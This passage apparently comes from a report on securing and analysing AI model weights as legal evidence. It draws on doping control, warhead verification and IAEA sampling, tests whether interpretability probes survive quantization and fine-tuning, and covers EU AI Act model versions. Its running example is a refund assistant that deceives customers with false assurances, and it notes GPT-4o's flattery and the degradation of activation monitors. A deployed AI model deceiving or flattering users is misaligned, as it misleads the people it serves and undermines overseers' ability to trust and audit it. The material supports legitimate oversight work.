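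5. If B does not confirm A, the result counts as negative. The laboratory then has to investigate the discrepancy, because the A result may still have been right. The substance could have degraded in storage, for example.

The distinction in the third step is useful for any inspection. An accused party can halt the procedure by pointing to a specific defect in the seal or the number, but not merely by refusing to cooperate.

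### Who must prove that a mistake mattered

Collectors and laboratories sometimes break custody rules. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), a hearing panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed them. To overturn this presumption, the athlete has to show that the laboratory probably departed from the rules and that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that it did not.

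The organisation has to prove this to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above the balance of probability but below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A similar rule covers mistakes in collecting and handling the sample. The Code gives the example of an athlete who did not get proper notice of the B sample's opening. The proof is adequate in that case if an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw no irregularities.

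A baseball case shows what can happen under a different rule. In October 2011, the collector of a urine sample from Milwaukee Brewers player Ryan Braun kept it at home for about 44 hours over a weekend instead of shipping it the same day. The seals were intact when it reached the laboratory, which found elevated testosterone. Braun's side challenged the chain of custody, and an arbitrator overturned his 50-game suspension in February 2012. In August 2013, Braun admitted that he had used a banned substance in 2011.

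Baseball has its own programme, so the Code did not apply. Under the Code, Braun would have had to show that a weekend in a sealed bottle could reasonably have produced a positive test, which seems hard. The delay might not even have been a breach, since the World Anti-Doping Agency now allows up to seven days for shipping urine when there are logistical reasons.

The Code's rule prevents harmless errors from invalidating good evidence, but the presumption behind it depends on accreditation, proficiency tests and witnesses. Nobody seems to accredit laboratories to collect or analyse model weights, so a court that gave an interpretability laboratory the same presumption today would be trusting it without those checks.

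### Three ways to authenticate a warhead

Nuclear disarmament raises a problem much closer to model identity. A country that promises to dismantle 100 warheads could present 100 convincing fakes and hide the real ones. A provider could similarly hand over a harmless checkpoint in place of the one in dispute. In both cases, the inspector must detect the substitution without learning the secrets of a genuine item.

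Existing treaties mostly avoid the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need more than these counts. AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, separates accountancy (confirming there are no warheads beyond the agreed number), provenance (keeping an adequate chain of custody for warheads on their way to dismantlement) and authentication (checking the warheads when they arrive). NTI, an American non-profit organisation, also separates authentication from provenance. Inspectors can gain confidence that a warhead is real in three ways.

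In attribute measurement, the parties agree on properties that a real warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. An instrument measures them behind an information barrier, which shows the inspector only whether the item passed. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out two weaknesses. The list of attributes may be sensitive, and if it is incomplete, someone could build a hoax object that passes every test.

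In the trusted template method, the inspector compares the item's radiation with that of a warhead known to be genuine. A US system called TRIS does this with only 16 numbers per item. Newer proposals encrypt both measurements in the same way and compare only the results, which the 2017 paper likens to hashes. The method works only if the reference warhead is real. One solution is to measure a warhead as it comes off a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

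Inspectors use tags, seals and continuous observation to track a warhead without a break from the missile to the dismantlement plant. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a cryptographic record that would let treaty partners track each warhead without intrusive physical inspections. Its reliability would depend on the accuracy of its entries.

Each method has a rough equivalent for models:

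| Warheads | Models | How a cheat could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Measured attributes | Behavioural tests, such as benchmarks and fingerprint questions | Supply another model that gives the expected answers |
| Comparison with a trusted template | Comparison with a reference hash | Have the inspector record the hash of a model that never served users |
| Unbroken provenance | A custody record that starts at the production server | Switch the weights before the record starts, or during a gap in it |

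A hash is much stricter than a warhead template, which any warhead of the same design should match. Replaying logged outputs is closer to a template because it tolerates small differences.

The reference hash has the same main weakness as a warhead template. It is of little use if the provider chose the file that was hashed. The file must come from a server that was answering real customers, much as the template should come from a deployed missile.

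### How many servers to inspect

A provider may run a model on a thousand servers, and some may have different weights because of a test, a gradual update or deliberate fraud. The IAEA has a similar problem with stores full of containers, and uses an approximate formula to decide how many to measure:

$$n \approx N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number that deviate, β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them, and *n* is the number to inspect.

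If an inspector picks *n* of the *N* items at random, the probability of missing any particular deviating item is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the probability of missing all *d* of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers run different weights and the regulator wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, so β is 0.05. The fiftieth root of 0.05 is about 0.9418, and 1,000 × (1 − 0.9418) is about 58.2. The regulator should therefore inspect 59 servers chosen at random. An exact calculation gives 57, so the formula's sample is two servers larger than necessary.

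The number depends mostly on the share of deviating servers. With 500 deviating servers among 10,000, the regulator would need 60, only one more. If eight of 1,000 servers deviated, it would need 313, and if only one did, it would need 950.

The regulator therefore has to decide in advance how much deviation matters. The IAEA bases this on the amount of material that could make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. If each container holds half a kilogram, a country would have to empty 16 containers to get that much, so *d* is 16. A regulator could similarly base its threshold on the share of customers that a deviating group of servers could affect.

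The calculation is valid only if the operator cannot switch weights after learning which servers the inspectors have chosen. Moving plutonium between containers takes time and leaves traces, but a server can load another model in minutes. Anti-doping collectors deal with a similar risk by giving no notice and then watching the athlete continuously. The regulator could require the operator to stop loading weights before the draw and not resume until the hashing ends, while inspectors watch the storage and network traffic.

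A better approach may be to collect the evidence before choosing the sample. If every server has already deposited a hash of its recent conversations, the regulator can draw 59 servers and replay some of their logged answers against the reference weights. The provider cannot change answers that customers have already received. The regulator could even draw servers from the March logs in June, if the provider had deposited the hashes in March. Replay is less certain than a hash comparison, though, and the regulator would need enough text from each server.

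The list of servers also has to be complete. The IAEA uses swipes to check both the correctness and the completeness of a country's declaration, because inspecting only declared sites would miss a secret one. A provider could leave servers off its list or rent extra ones during busy hours. Comparing the list with records of where customers' requests went would expose most omissions.

A clean result from 59 servers means that the inspection would probably have caught a deviation on 50 or more servers, but it does not show which weights produced a particular conversation. Finding a deviating server does not prove that it handled the disputed messages, either. The Court of Arbitration for Sport made a similar distinction in 2018. Investigators had found that Russian officials swapped urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, but the court annulled the sanctions of 28 athletes because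 the evidence against each of them was insufficient.

### What carries over to weights

Splitting a sample is much easier with weights than with urine. An athlete's A and B bottles share one limited supply, and if the A sample contains several banned substances, B may not hold enough urine to confirm them all. Weights can be copied in full any number of times, so the provider, the regulator and a neutral custodian could each have a complete copy for the price of a few hard drives.

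In doping control, the B sample guards against contamination or a mix-up in the A bottle. Comparing two hashes provides the same check for weights in minutes, so a second copy of the weights does not serve as a second test the way a B sample does. If two experts get different results from files with the same hash, the weights are identical, so the difference must come from the inputs, software, precision or method, or from a mistake by one of the experts. The OPCW's practice of using two laboratories is therefore the better model. Two teams should analyse the same weights independently, preferably with different tools.

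Perfect copying also helps thieves and cheats, because someone can steal a weights file by copying it and leave the original unchanged, whereas a stolen urine sample is missing from storage. The parties should therefore make as few sealed copies as possible.

Replacing a weights file is easier to hide than replacing a doping sample. At the 2014 Sochi Olympics, Russian officials had to find a way to open supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles, and investigators later looked for scratches inside the caps. Replacing a file leaves no such physical marks, so investigators depend on a hash stored where the file's holder cannot edit it.

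Inspectors may not be able to go back for a second sample of a model's weights. OPCW (2026) reports that a team in Syria took a sample in August 2025 that tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, then returned in January 2026 and took four more from the same place to clarify the finding. An inspector who returns to a server after an update will find the new weights and usually no trace of the old ones in the chips. Old copies may survive in backups, but the inspector would then have to prove that the backup was the version that ran.

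Hiding a sample's identity behind a code works less well for models than for swipes, because an analyst can often recognise a model by talking to it. The laboratory could still hide which of several related checkpoints is the accused one. It could also include a control checkpoint, which it has trained to give false assurances about refunds, and a blank, which it has tested and found honest in such conversations. If the expert's probe fails to fire on the control or fires on the blank, its reading on the accused model deserves little weight.

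Like a metal seal, a digital seal cannot show where an item came from, so somebody has to record at collection whether the file was taken from a production server or an engineer's test folder.

### A collection protocol for the refund assistant

Suppose the regulator had acted on the first complaints in March, before the update. It would have needed legal power to enter the provider's premises or supervise its systems remotely, and a laboratory that neither side controlled. The protocol below borrows from all three inspection systems. "Server" means the whole group of machines when a large model needs several to hold one copy.

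| Task | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the service | Regulator | Arrives without notice and orders the provider not to load or change any weights, prompts or routing rules until collection ends |
| List the servers | Provider | Signs a list of every server that runs the assistant. The regulator checks it against traffic records |
| Save recent conversations | Neutral laboratory | Copies the last hour's log from every listed server before anyone knows which ones the regulator will draw |
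| Select the servers | Regulator | Draws 59 at random in front of the provider's representative, then adds any server that the logs name for a disputed conversation |
| Hash the files | Provider's engineer, with the laboratory's technician watching | Runs a program that the laboratory brings and both sides have inspected. It covers the weights, tokenizer, software and settings |
| Copy each distinct version | Neutral laboratory | Makes one working copy and one encrypted copy, and checks both against the hash from the server |
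| Hold the sealed copy | A custodian that takes no part in the analysis | Stores it offline. The provider, the regulator and a court each hold one share of the key, and any two shares open it |
| Analyse the working copy | Two teams of experts | Work separately on offline machines at the neutral laboratory. The provider's expert may watch but not interfere, and only agreed results leave the building |
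| Sign the custody record | Everyone present | Each party writes down its objections at the time. A refusal to sign goes into the record with the reason |

The regulator selects the servers because the provider could steer the regulator towards compliant ones. The provider's engineer runs the hashing because an outsider could crash a live service by mistake, but the engineer could tamper with the program's output. The technician should therefore start the program from the laboratory's own drive and compare a few results with hashes from a separate machine.

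Hashing the stored files doesn't establish which model the server was running, since it might have one model on its disk and another in its memory. To help check this, the laboratory can replay the saved conversations with the copied weights. If the scores are poor, the file on the disk probably did not produce the answers.

The key is divided so that the regulator cannot open the sealed copy alone and the provider cannot block access by losing its share. The sealed copy would be opened only if the working copy was lost, or if someone claimed that the working copy had changed and the hashes did not settle the matter. As with a B sample, the provider's representative or an independent witness should watch the opening.

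The analysis should take place at a neutral laboratory, not on the provider's premises. At Sochi, the host country's laboratory held the samples, which gave its officials the access they needed to swap them. A provider worried about theft of its weights could ask for the analysis to run in an enclave, or for its own guards at the laboratory door.

If the regulator starts only in June, most of the protocol still works, but it collects different evidence. Sampling 59 servers would test the weights running in June. For the March weights, the laboratory would have to copy the provider's archive, including every checkpoint from February to April, not just the one the provider recommends. The custody record would begin in June, so the regulator would need dated hashes or a replay of the March logs to show which checkpoints had served customers.

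## Whether findings survive quantization and fine-tuning

A search of the provider's archive may find only a close variant of the model that ran in March, such as the 16-bit original when the servers ran an 8-bit version, or a checkpoint from a week later. The regulator then has to argue that a finding about the archived version also holds for the one that ran. The strength of that argument depends on how the versions differ and on the kind of finding.

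### How rounding changes an activation

Quantization software replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, it divides the largest weight in a group by 7 to get the step between 4-bit values, or by 127 for 8-bit values. Suppose two neurons receive the input (1, 2) and each has a largest weight of 1.40. The 4-bit step is then 0.20. An expert's probe adds the two activations and fires if the total is above 4.80.

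| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron 1 | 1.40, 0.49 | 1.40, 0.485 | 1.40, 0.40 |
| Weights of neuron 2 | −0.31, 1.40 | −0.309, 1.40 | −0.40, 1.40 |
| Activations | 2.38, 2.49 | 2.37, 2.49 | 2.20, 2.40 |
| Probe score | 4.87 | 4.86 | 4.60 |
| Does the probe fire? | Yes | Yes | No |

Quantizing to 4 bits moved no weight by more than 0.09 and lowered the score by less than 6%, but it reversed the probe's result. If the input were twice as large, the score would be 9.74 at 16 bits and 9.20 at 4 bits, and the probe would fire on both.

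Quantization introduces rounding errors in every layer, and each layer also inherits errors from the layers before it. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) tracked these errors through Qwen3-32B after converting most of its weights to a 4-bit format. New errors tended to oppose the inherited ones and partly cancel them. A network of the same design with random weights showed almost no cancellation and ended with an error 5.5 times as large.

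Even with this cancellation, the final activations rotated by about 12.5 degrees on average. The most probable next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Chen and colleagues explain that the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, mostly preserves the scores of the top-ranked tokens. A probe reads the activations directly, so it may not have that protection.

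Quantization can also change a model's behavior. Singh and Sajjad (2025) found in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* that Llama-2-7B's accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell by 14% at 4 bits. The parties may therefore dispute which precision was deployed.

### How fine-tuning moves, weakens or creates features

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way improves the model's answers on the new training data, with no constraint to preserve the directions that an expert's probe measures.

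Suppose a false statement adds 6 units to the activations along the probe's direction. If fine-tuning rotates the model's direction for false statements by 60 degrees without changing its strength, the probe's reading falls to 6 × cos 60° = 3. The reading also falls to 3 if fine-tuning leaves the direction alone but halves its strength. The old probe's reading therefore doesn't show which change occurred, although in the first case the model still represents falsehood as strongly as before and a newly trained probe would detect it.

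Fine-tuning can also create a feature that the earlier model lacked. A probe built on the earlier model might miss the new feature, or fire on it for the wrong reason.

### Measurements of probes

The most direct test is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes fixed while applying 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates quantized the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a 4-bit version of the model.

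The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. AUC measures how well the probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. A large drop is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC, and an unusable probe has an AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
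| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The effect depended heavily on what the probe detected. Personal-data probes suffered large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with only 8% for refusal probes. A small average drop can also hide a larger one at the strict thresholds that a court would probably want. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of requests caught fell by 10 percentage points.

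The signal was usually still present but had moved. When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair also worked. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculated a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations failed, as expected.

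Other researchers broadly agree that fine-tuning harms probes more than quantization does, but quantization can also harm them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear damage after refusal training and much less after quantization alone, although probes on Qwen2.5-3B degraded at 4 bits, mainly in one layer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that a measure of altered safety training had the same value for one modified model at 16 and 4 bits.

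The strongest contrary result comes from a pilot in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026). It measured how similar each model's representations of different emotions were to one another, before and after 8-bit conversion. The patterns of similarity before and after conversion had a correlation of 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.215 in Mistral 7B. An expert therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model at 8 bits will hold for another.

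Precision can also differ when the stored weights are the same, because servers may calculate in different number formats. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes across three batch sizes and three formats. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth generated token, 12.9% changed if the two runs had generated different text, and 0.15% if the text matched. A replay forces the model to follow the logged tokens, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to replays.

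Two of Khatri's warnings apply to expert reports. Overall accuracy at the twentieth token moved by 0.31 points even though 2.76% of verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The tasks, sentiment and spam detection, were also fairly easy, and a lie detector with more borderline cases could be less stable. One combination failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations grew too large for the float16 format, and most of the saved values were not valid numbers.

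### Measurements of autoencoder features and circuits

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept a sparse autoencoder fixed and rounded the weights of the model it was applied to. Features counted as surviving if their activity on the same text before and after rounding correlated above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Bits per weight | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Features surviving in Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
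|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

Gemma predicted text better after quantization to 7 bits, but nearly one in five features failed the test. So a provider who cites unchanged performance as proof that quantization changed nothing could be wrong about the features an expert relies on.

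Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded but not destroyed, and none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5. Features with high peak activations held up best. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Before running the quantized model, an expert can use peak activation to guess which features need checking.

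These figures look much worse than the probe results at 4 bits. Part of the gap probably comes from the rounding method, since the autoencoder study simulated the simplest one and the probe study used methods that companies deploy. The measures also differ. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it can stay the same while every reading shifts.

Earlier work on compressed models was more encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders built for the original models worked only slightly worse on the compressed ones. But removing weights differs from rounding them, and many of the study's measures were averages that could hide damage to individual features.

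Quantization can make a circuit search fail even if the circuit is intact. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated search for a known circuit in GPT-2. At 32 bits, the search identified the circuit's connections with an AUC of 0.98. With all weights and activations at 8 bits, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patching a single connection often has a tiny effect, and the 8-bit arithmetic rounded many of these effects to zero. Keeping only the component under test at 32 bits brought the AUC back to 0.96.

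An expert studying an 8-bit model should therefore load the exact 8-bit weights but do the patching arithmetic at higher precision. The expert must also check that the model still favours the recorded answers at that precision.

Quantization can also change how many neurons contribute strongly to a model's answers. In Singh and Sajjad's tests, going from 16 to 4 bits lowered that number from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but raised it from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B.

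### Measuring what changed between two checkpoints

If both checkpoints still exist, an expert can study the difference between them directly, which researchers call model diffing. This method aims to show the effects of the weight changes that hashes can identify. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to the way programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code.

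The main tool, a crosscoder, is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. The expert feeds the same text to both and records their activations at the same layer. The crosscoder learns a single list of features but gives each feature *j* two directions, one for the old model and one for the new. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

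A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, 1 means only the new model uses it, and 0 means only the old one does. If the lengths are 2 in the new model and 0.1 in the old, the value is 0.975, and the feature counts as new.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 and found features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and concluded that most of the apparently new features were artefacts. The training method penalised long directions, so it could shrink a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model still used the feature. It could also represent a concept shared by both models as two separate features, one for each model.

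Minder and colleagues largely fixed both faults by limiting how many features can be active at once. Some of the features that still appeared new respond to false information, and others are involved in refusals. In the refund dispute, an expert using the older kind of crosscoder might testify that the April update created a deception feature that the March model already had.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) say that standard crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. They tested it on 10 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts, and it found directions that caused the altered behaviour.

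The expert may not need the provider's fine-tuning data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) trained its crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. But model diffing requires both sets of weights, so the expert cannot use it if the provider has deleted the March checkpoint.

### When experts disagree about the same copy

Opposing experts can reach different conclusions even when their files have the same hash. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this could happen in a search for circuits in GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

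Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the search method, how to disable a component, the measure of success and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 18,480 planned analyses. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a provider might file under the EU AI Act, saying roughly where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components take part.

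The flip rate *F* is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree about what the provider should file:

$$F = 1-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number that gave statement *c*. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components in early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that it came from a few components in late layers. If all analysts had used the same measure of success, the flip rate would still have been 59.4%. When Mahale removed circuit size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.1%. At equal size, the circuits agreed more often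 than random ones did, so they carry some information.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a provider can file such a finding. The provider lists every defensible way to do the analysis, runs them all, and calculates the share π\* that gives the most common statement. The finding passes if

$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

where α is the disagreement that the authority will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to agree. None of the six types of statement that Mahale tried passed. Even the simplest, with only two possible answers, reached just 72.9%.

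The rule would suit a regulator because it doesn't require anyone to decide which method is correct. But it counts every combination of settings equally, though competent experts would probably prefer some to others. A party could also improve its score by listing only settings whose results agree, so the opposing expert should be allowed to add to the list. The numbers come from one small model and one task.

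Larger models show a similar problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automated search methods to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 for large components and 0.16 for individual neurons. The circuits one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for large components.

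To separate differences between copies from differences between methods, the experts can run both methods on both copies. In these invented results, each figure is the share of refund assurances on which a probe fired:

| | 16-bit master | 8-bit deployed file |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's method | 82% | 80% |
| Provider's method | 55% | 53% |

If the regulator's expert had tested only the master and the provider's expert only the deployed file, the court would have seen results of 82% and 53% and might have attributed the gap to the conversion. The full table shows that 2 points of the gap come from which copy was tested and 27 from which method was used.

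### A test for carrying a finding over

An expert who has the deployed weights should normally analyse those. A carry-over test is useful if the expert built the tools on another copy, or if the provider says that an existing finding does not apply to the deployed model. It could work like this:

1. Before running anything, the parties agree how large a change would alter the conclusion.
2. The expert runs the same recorded tokens through both copies, using the same probe or autoencoder and the same threshold.
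3. The expert records the verdict on each conversation for both copies, because totals can hide changes that cancel out.
4. The expert reports the overall change with error bars, along with the share of verdicts that changed.
5. The expert repeats the procedure on control cases with known answers.

Suppose the probe fires on *b* conversations only in the examined copy and on *c* only in the deployed one, out of *n* in total. The change and its approximate standard error are

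$$\text{change}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

With 200 conversations, *b* = 12 and *c* = 4, the change is −4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −8 to 0. If the parties had agreed to tolerate a change of up to 10 points in either direction, the finding would carry over. But 8% of the individual verdicts changed, so the regulator would need to be more careful about claims concerning a single conversation.

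A small test can't show that nothing changed. If one verdict changes in each direction across 20 conversations, the net change is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either way.

These error bars cover only the variation from the choice of conversations, and they assume the conversations are independent. The expert should also train the probe several times on different samples, as Duan did, to see how much the results depend on the training.

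The simplest control is to compare a copy with itself. Duan did this in the autoencoder study, and every feature survived, so the procedure itself was not creating differences. The expert should also run the probe on two control checkpoints at the deployed precision, one that gives false refund assurances and one that is honest. Lan and colleagues also recommend running interpretability methods on random models or scrambled labels, where a sound method should stop working.

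If the probe fails these controls, the expert can retrain it or map the activations, as in Duan's repair. The prompts used for either method should come from outside the dispute. Otherwise the expert could tune the probe, even unintentionally, until it gave the desired result.

### What to redo at the deployed precision

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the findings below are a tentative starting point for larger ones.

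| Finding | The copies differ only in precision | The copies differ by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading far from its threshold | Check a sample at 8 bits, and redo everything at 4 bits | Test the probe on controls, repair it if necessary, and redo the analysis |
| Probe reading close to its threshold | Redo | Redo after the same checks |
| A particular autoencoder feature | Check that feature at 8 bits, and redo the analysis below 8 bits | Compare the checkpoints by model diffing, then redo |
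| A circuit or a list of important neurons | Redo, with high-precision arithmetic for any patching | Redo |

Sometimes nobody has the deployed file. If it was quantized from a master copy that still exists, the expert can quantize that copy with every method the provider might plausibly have used and report the range of results.

A lost fine-tuned checkpoint has no comparable substitute unless the provider can repeat the training exactly. The expert could examine the versions released before and after it. If both contain the same deception feature, the missing version probably contained it too. Finding the feature in neither is weaker evidence that the missing version lacked it, because a model can acquire a behaviour in one release and lose it in the next, as GPT-4o did with its flattery in April 2025.

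## Which version of the model is legally relevant

Comparing two checkpoints is useful only if the parties know which one the legal claim concerns. The regulator in the refund dispute has focused on the March model because it gave the false assurances. For other claims against the same provider, the regulator would need an earlier or later version.

### Five candidate versions

Suppose the provider tested a January checkpoint and published the results in a safety report. It then fine-tuned the model further and released it in February. During March it served an experimental variant to a tenth of its users. It replaced the weights in April, and that version is still running in June.

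| Version | In the refund dispute | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | The January checkpoint | Did the provider publish a false or misleading safety report? |
| Placed on the market | The February release | Was the product defective when customers first received it? |
| Running at the incident | The weights and serving configuration behind each March conversation | Did the assistant deceive this customer? |
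| Current | The April version | Is the breach continuing, and should a court order the provider to stop? |
| One branch among several | The March variant | Which customers did the fault affect? |

How much a finding matters depends on the legal question. If the June file contains the April weights, the provider can fairly object that the expert examined the wrong model for a claim about the March conversations. That objection would not help it resist an order to fix the assistant, because the order would apply to the April version.

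A claim about the safety report requires examining two versions of the model. If the report gave a 1% rate of false statements and the January checkpoint scored 1%, the figure is accurate, but most readers would assume it described the product on sale. To show that the report was misleading, the regulator would have to compare the January checkpoint with the February release and find that the release behaved much worse.

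If the provider served several branches at once, the regulator has to assign each conversation to one of them. Complaints can help before anyone examines the weights. If 60% of complaints came from the 10% of users who had one branch, those users complained 13.5 times as often as everyone else. That would be a good reason to examine that branch first, although it wouldn't show what was wrong with it.

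### What the Commission counts as one model

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models without specifying where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the word "model" broadly. The Commission notes that developers distil models (train one on another's outputs), quantize them and merge them as they work, which makes any single model hard to delineate.

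In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the result of such later work as "never a new model".

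If the refund company pre-trained its own general-purpose model, then the January checkpoint, the February release, the March variant, the April update and any 8-bit conversions would all be one model under the guidelines. An interpretability expert would still have to treat them separately, because their files have different hashes and a probe that works on one may fail on another. A version from a fresh pre-training run would be a new model, even if the company sold it under the old name.

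The Commission uses a different test when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most capable models). A rough indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A fine-tuning run that used 1% of the original compute would fall far below it.

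If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for an original model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, which could spend as much compute after release as before and still have the same model. The legal effect of a change therefore depends on who makes it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be unclear who made the change, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

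If the refund company had lightly fine-tuned somebody else's open model, it would probably not be the provider of a general-purpose model, but it could still have duties as the provider of an AI system built on one.

The broad definition helps the regulator because a provider cannot escape its duties by replacing the weights, or rely indefinitely on a test of the January checkpoint. The provider must keep its model's documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess that risk throughout the lifecycle. But the definition only settles which duties apply and to whom, so the regulator still has to prove which weights answered a customer in March.

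The definition may also affect deadlines. Under the European Commission's FAQ, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025. Since an update does not create a new model, a provider might argue that the later date still applies to weights it first served in 2026. The AI Office may soon have to answer such arguments. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

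Even the version "placed on the market" can be hard to identify. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. The relevant checkpoint might therefore be one that was never available to customers.

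The guidelines do not bind courts or providers, and they concern only the AI Act, not liability law. They seem to be still current. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to July 18, 2026, but that is probably a mistake, since the Commission's document is dated July 18, 2025.

### Modified models in other rules

The AI Act has a separate concept of "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. If another company makes the change and the system remains high-risk, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to that company.

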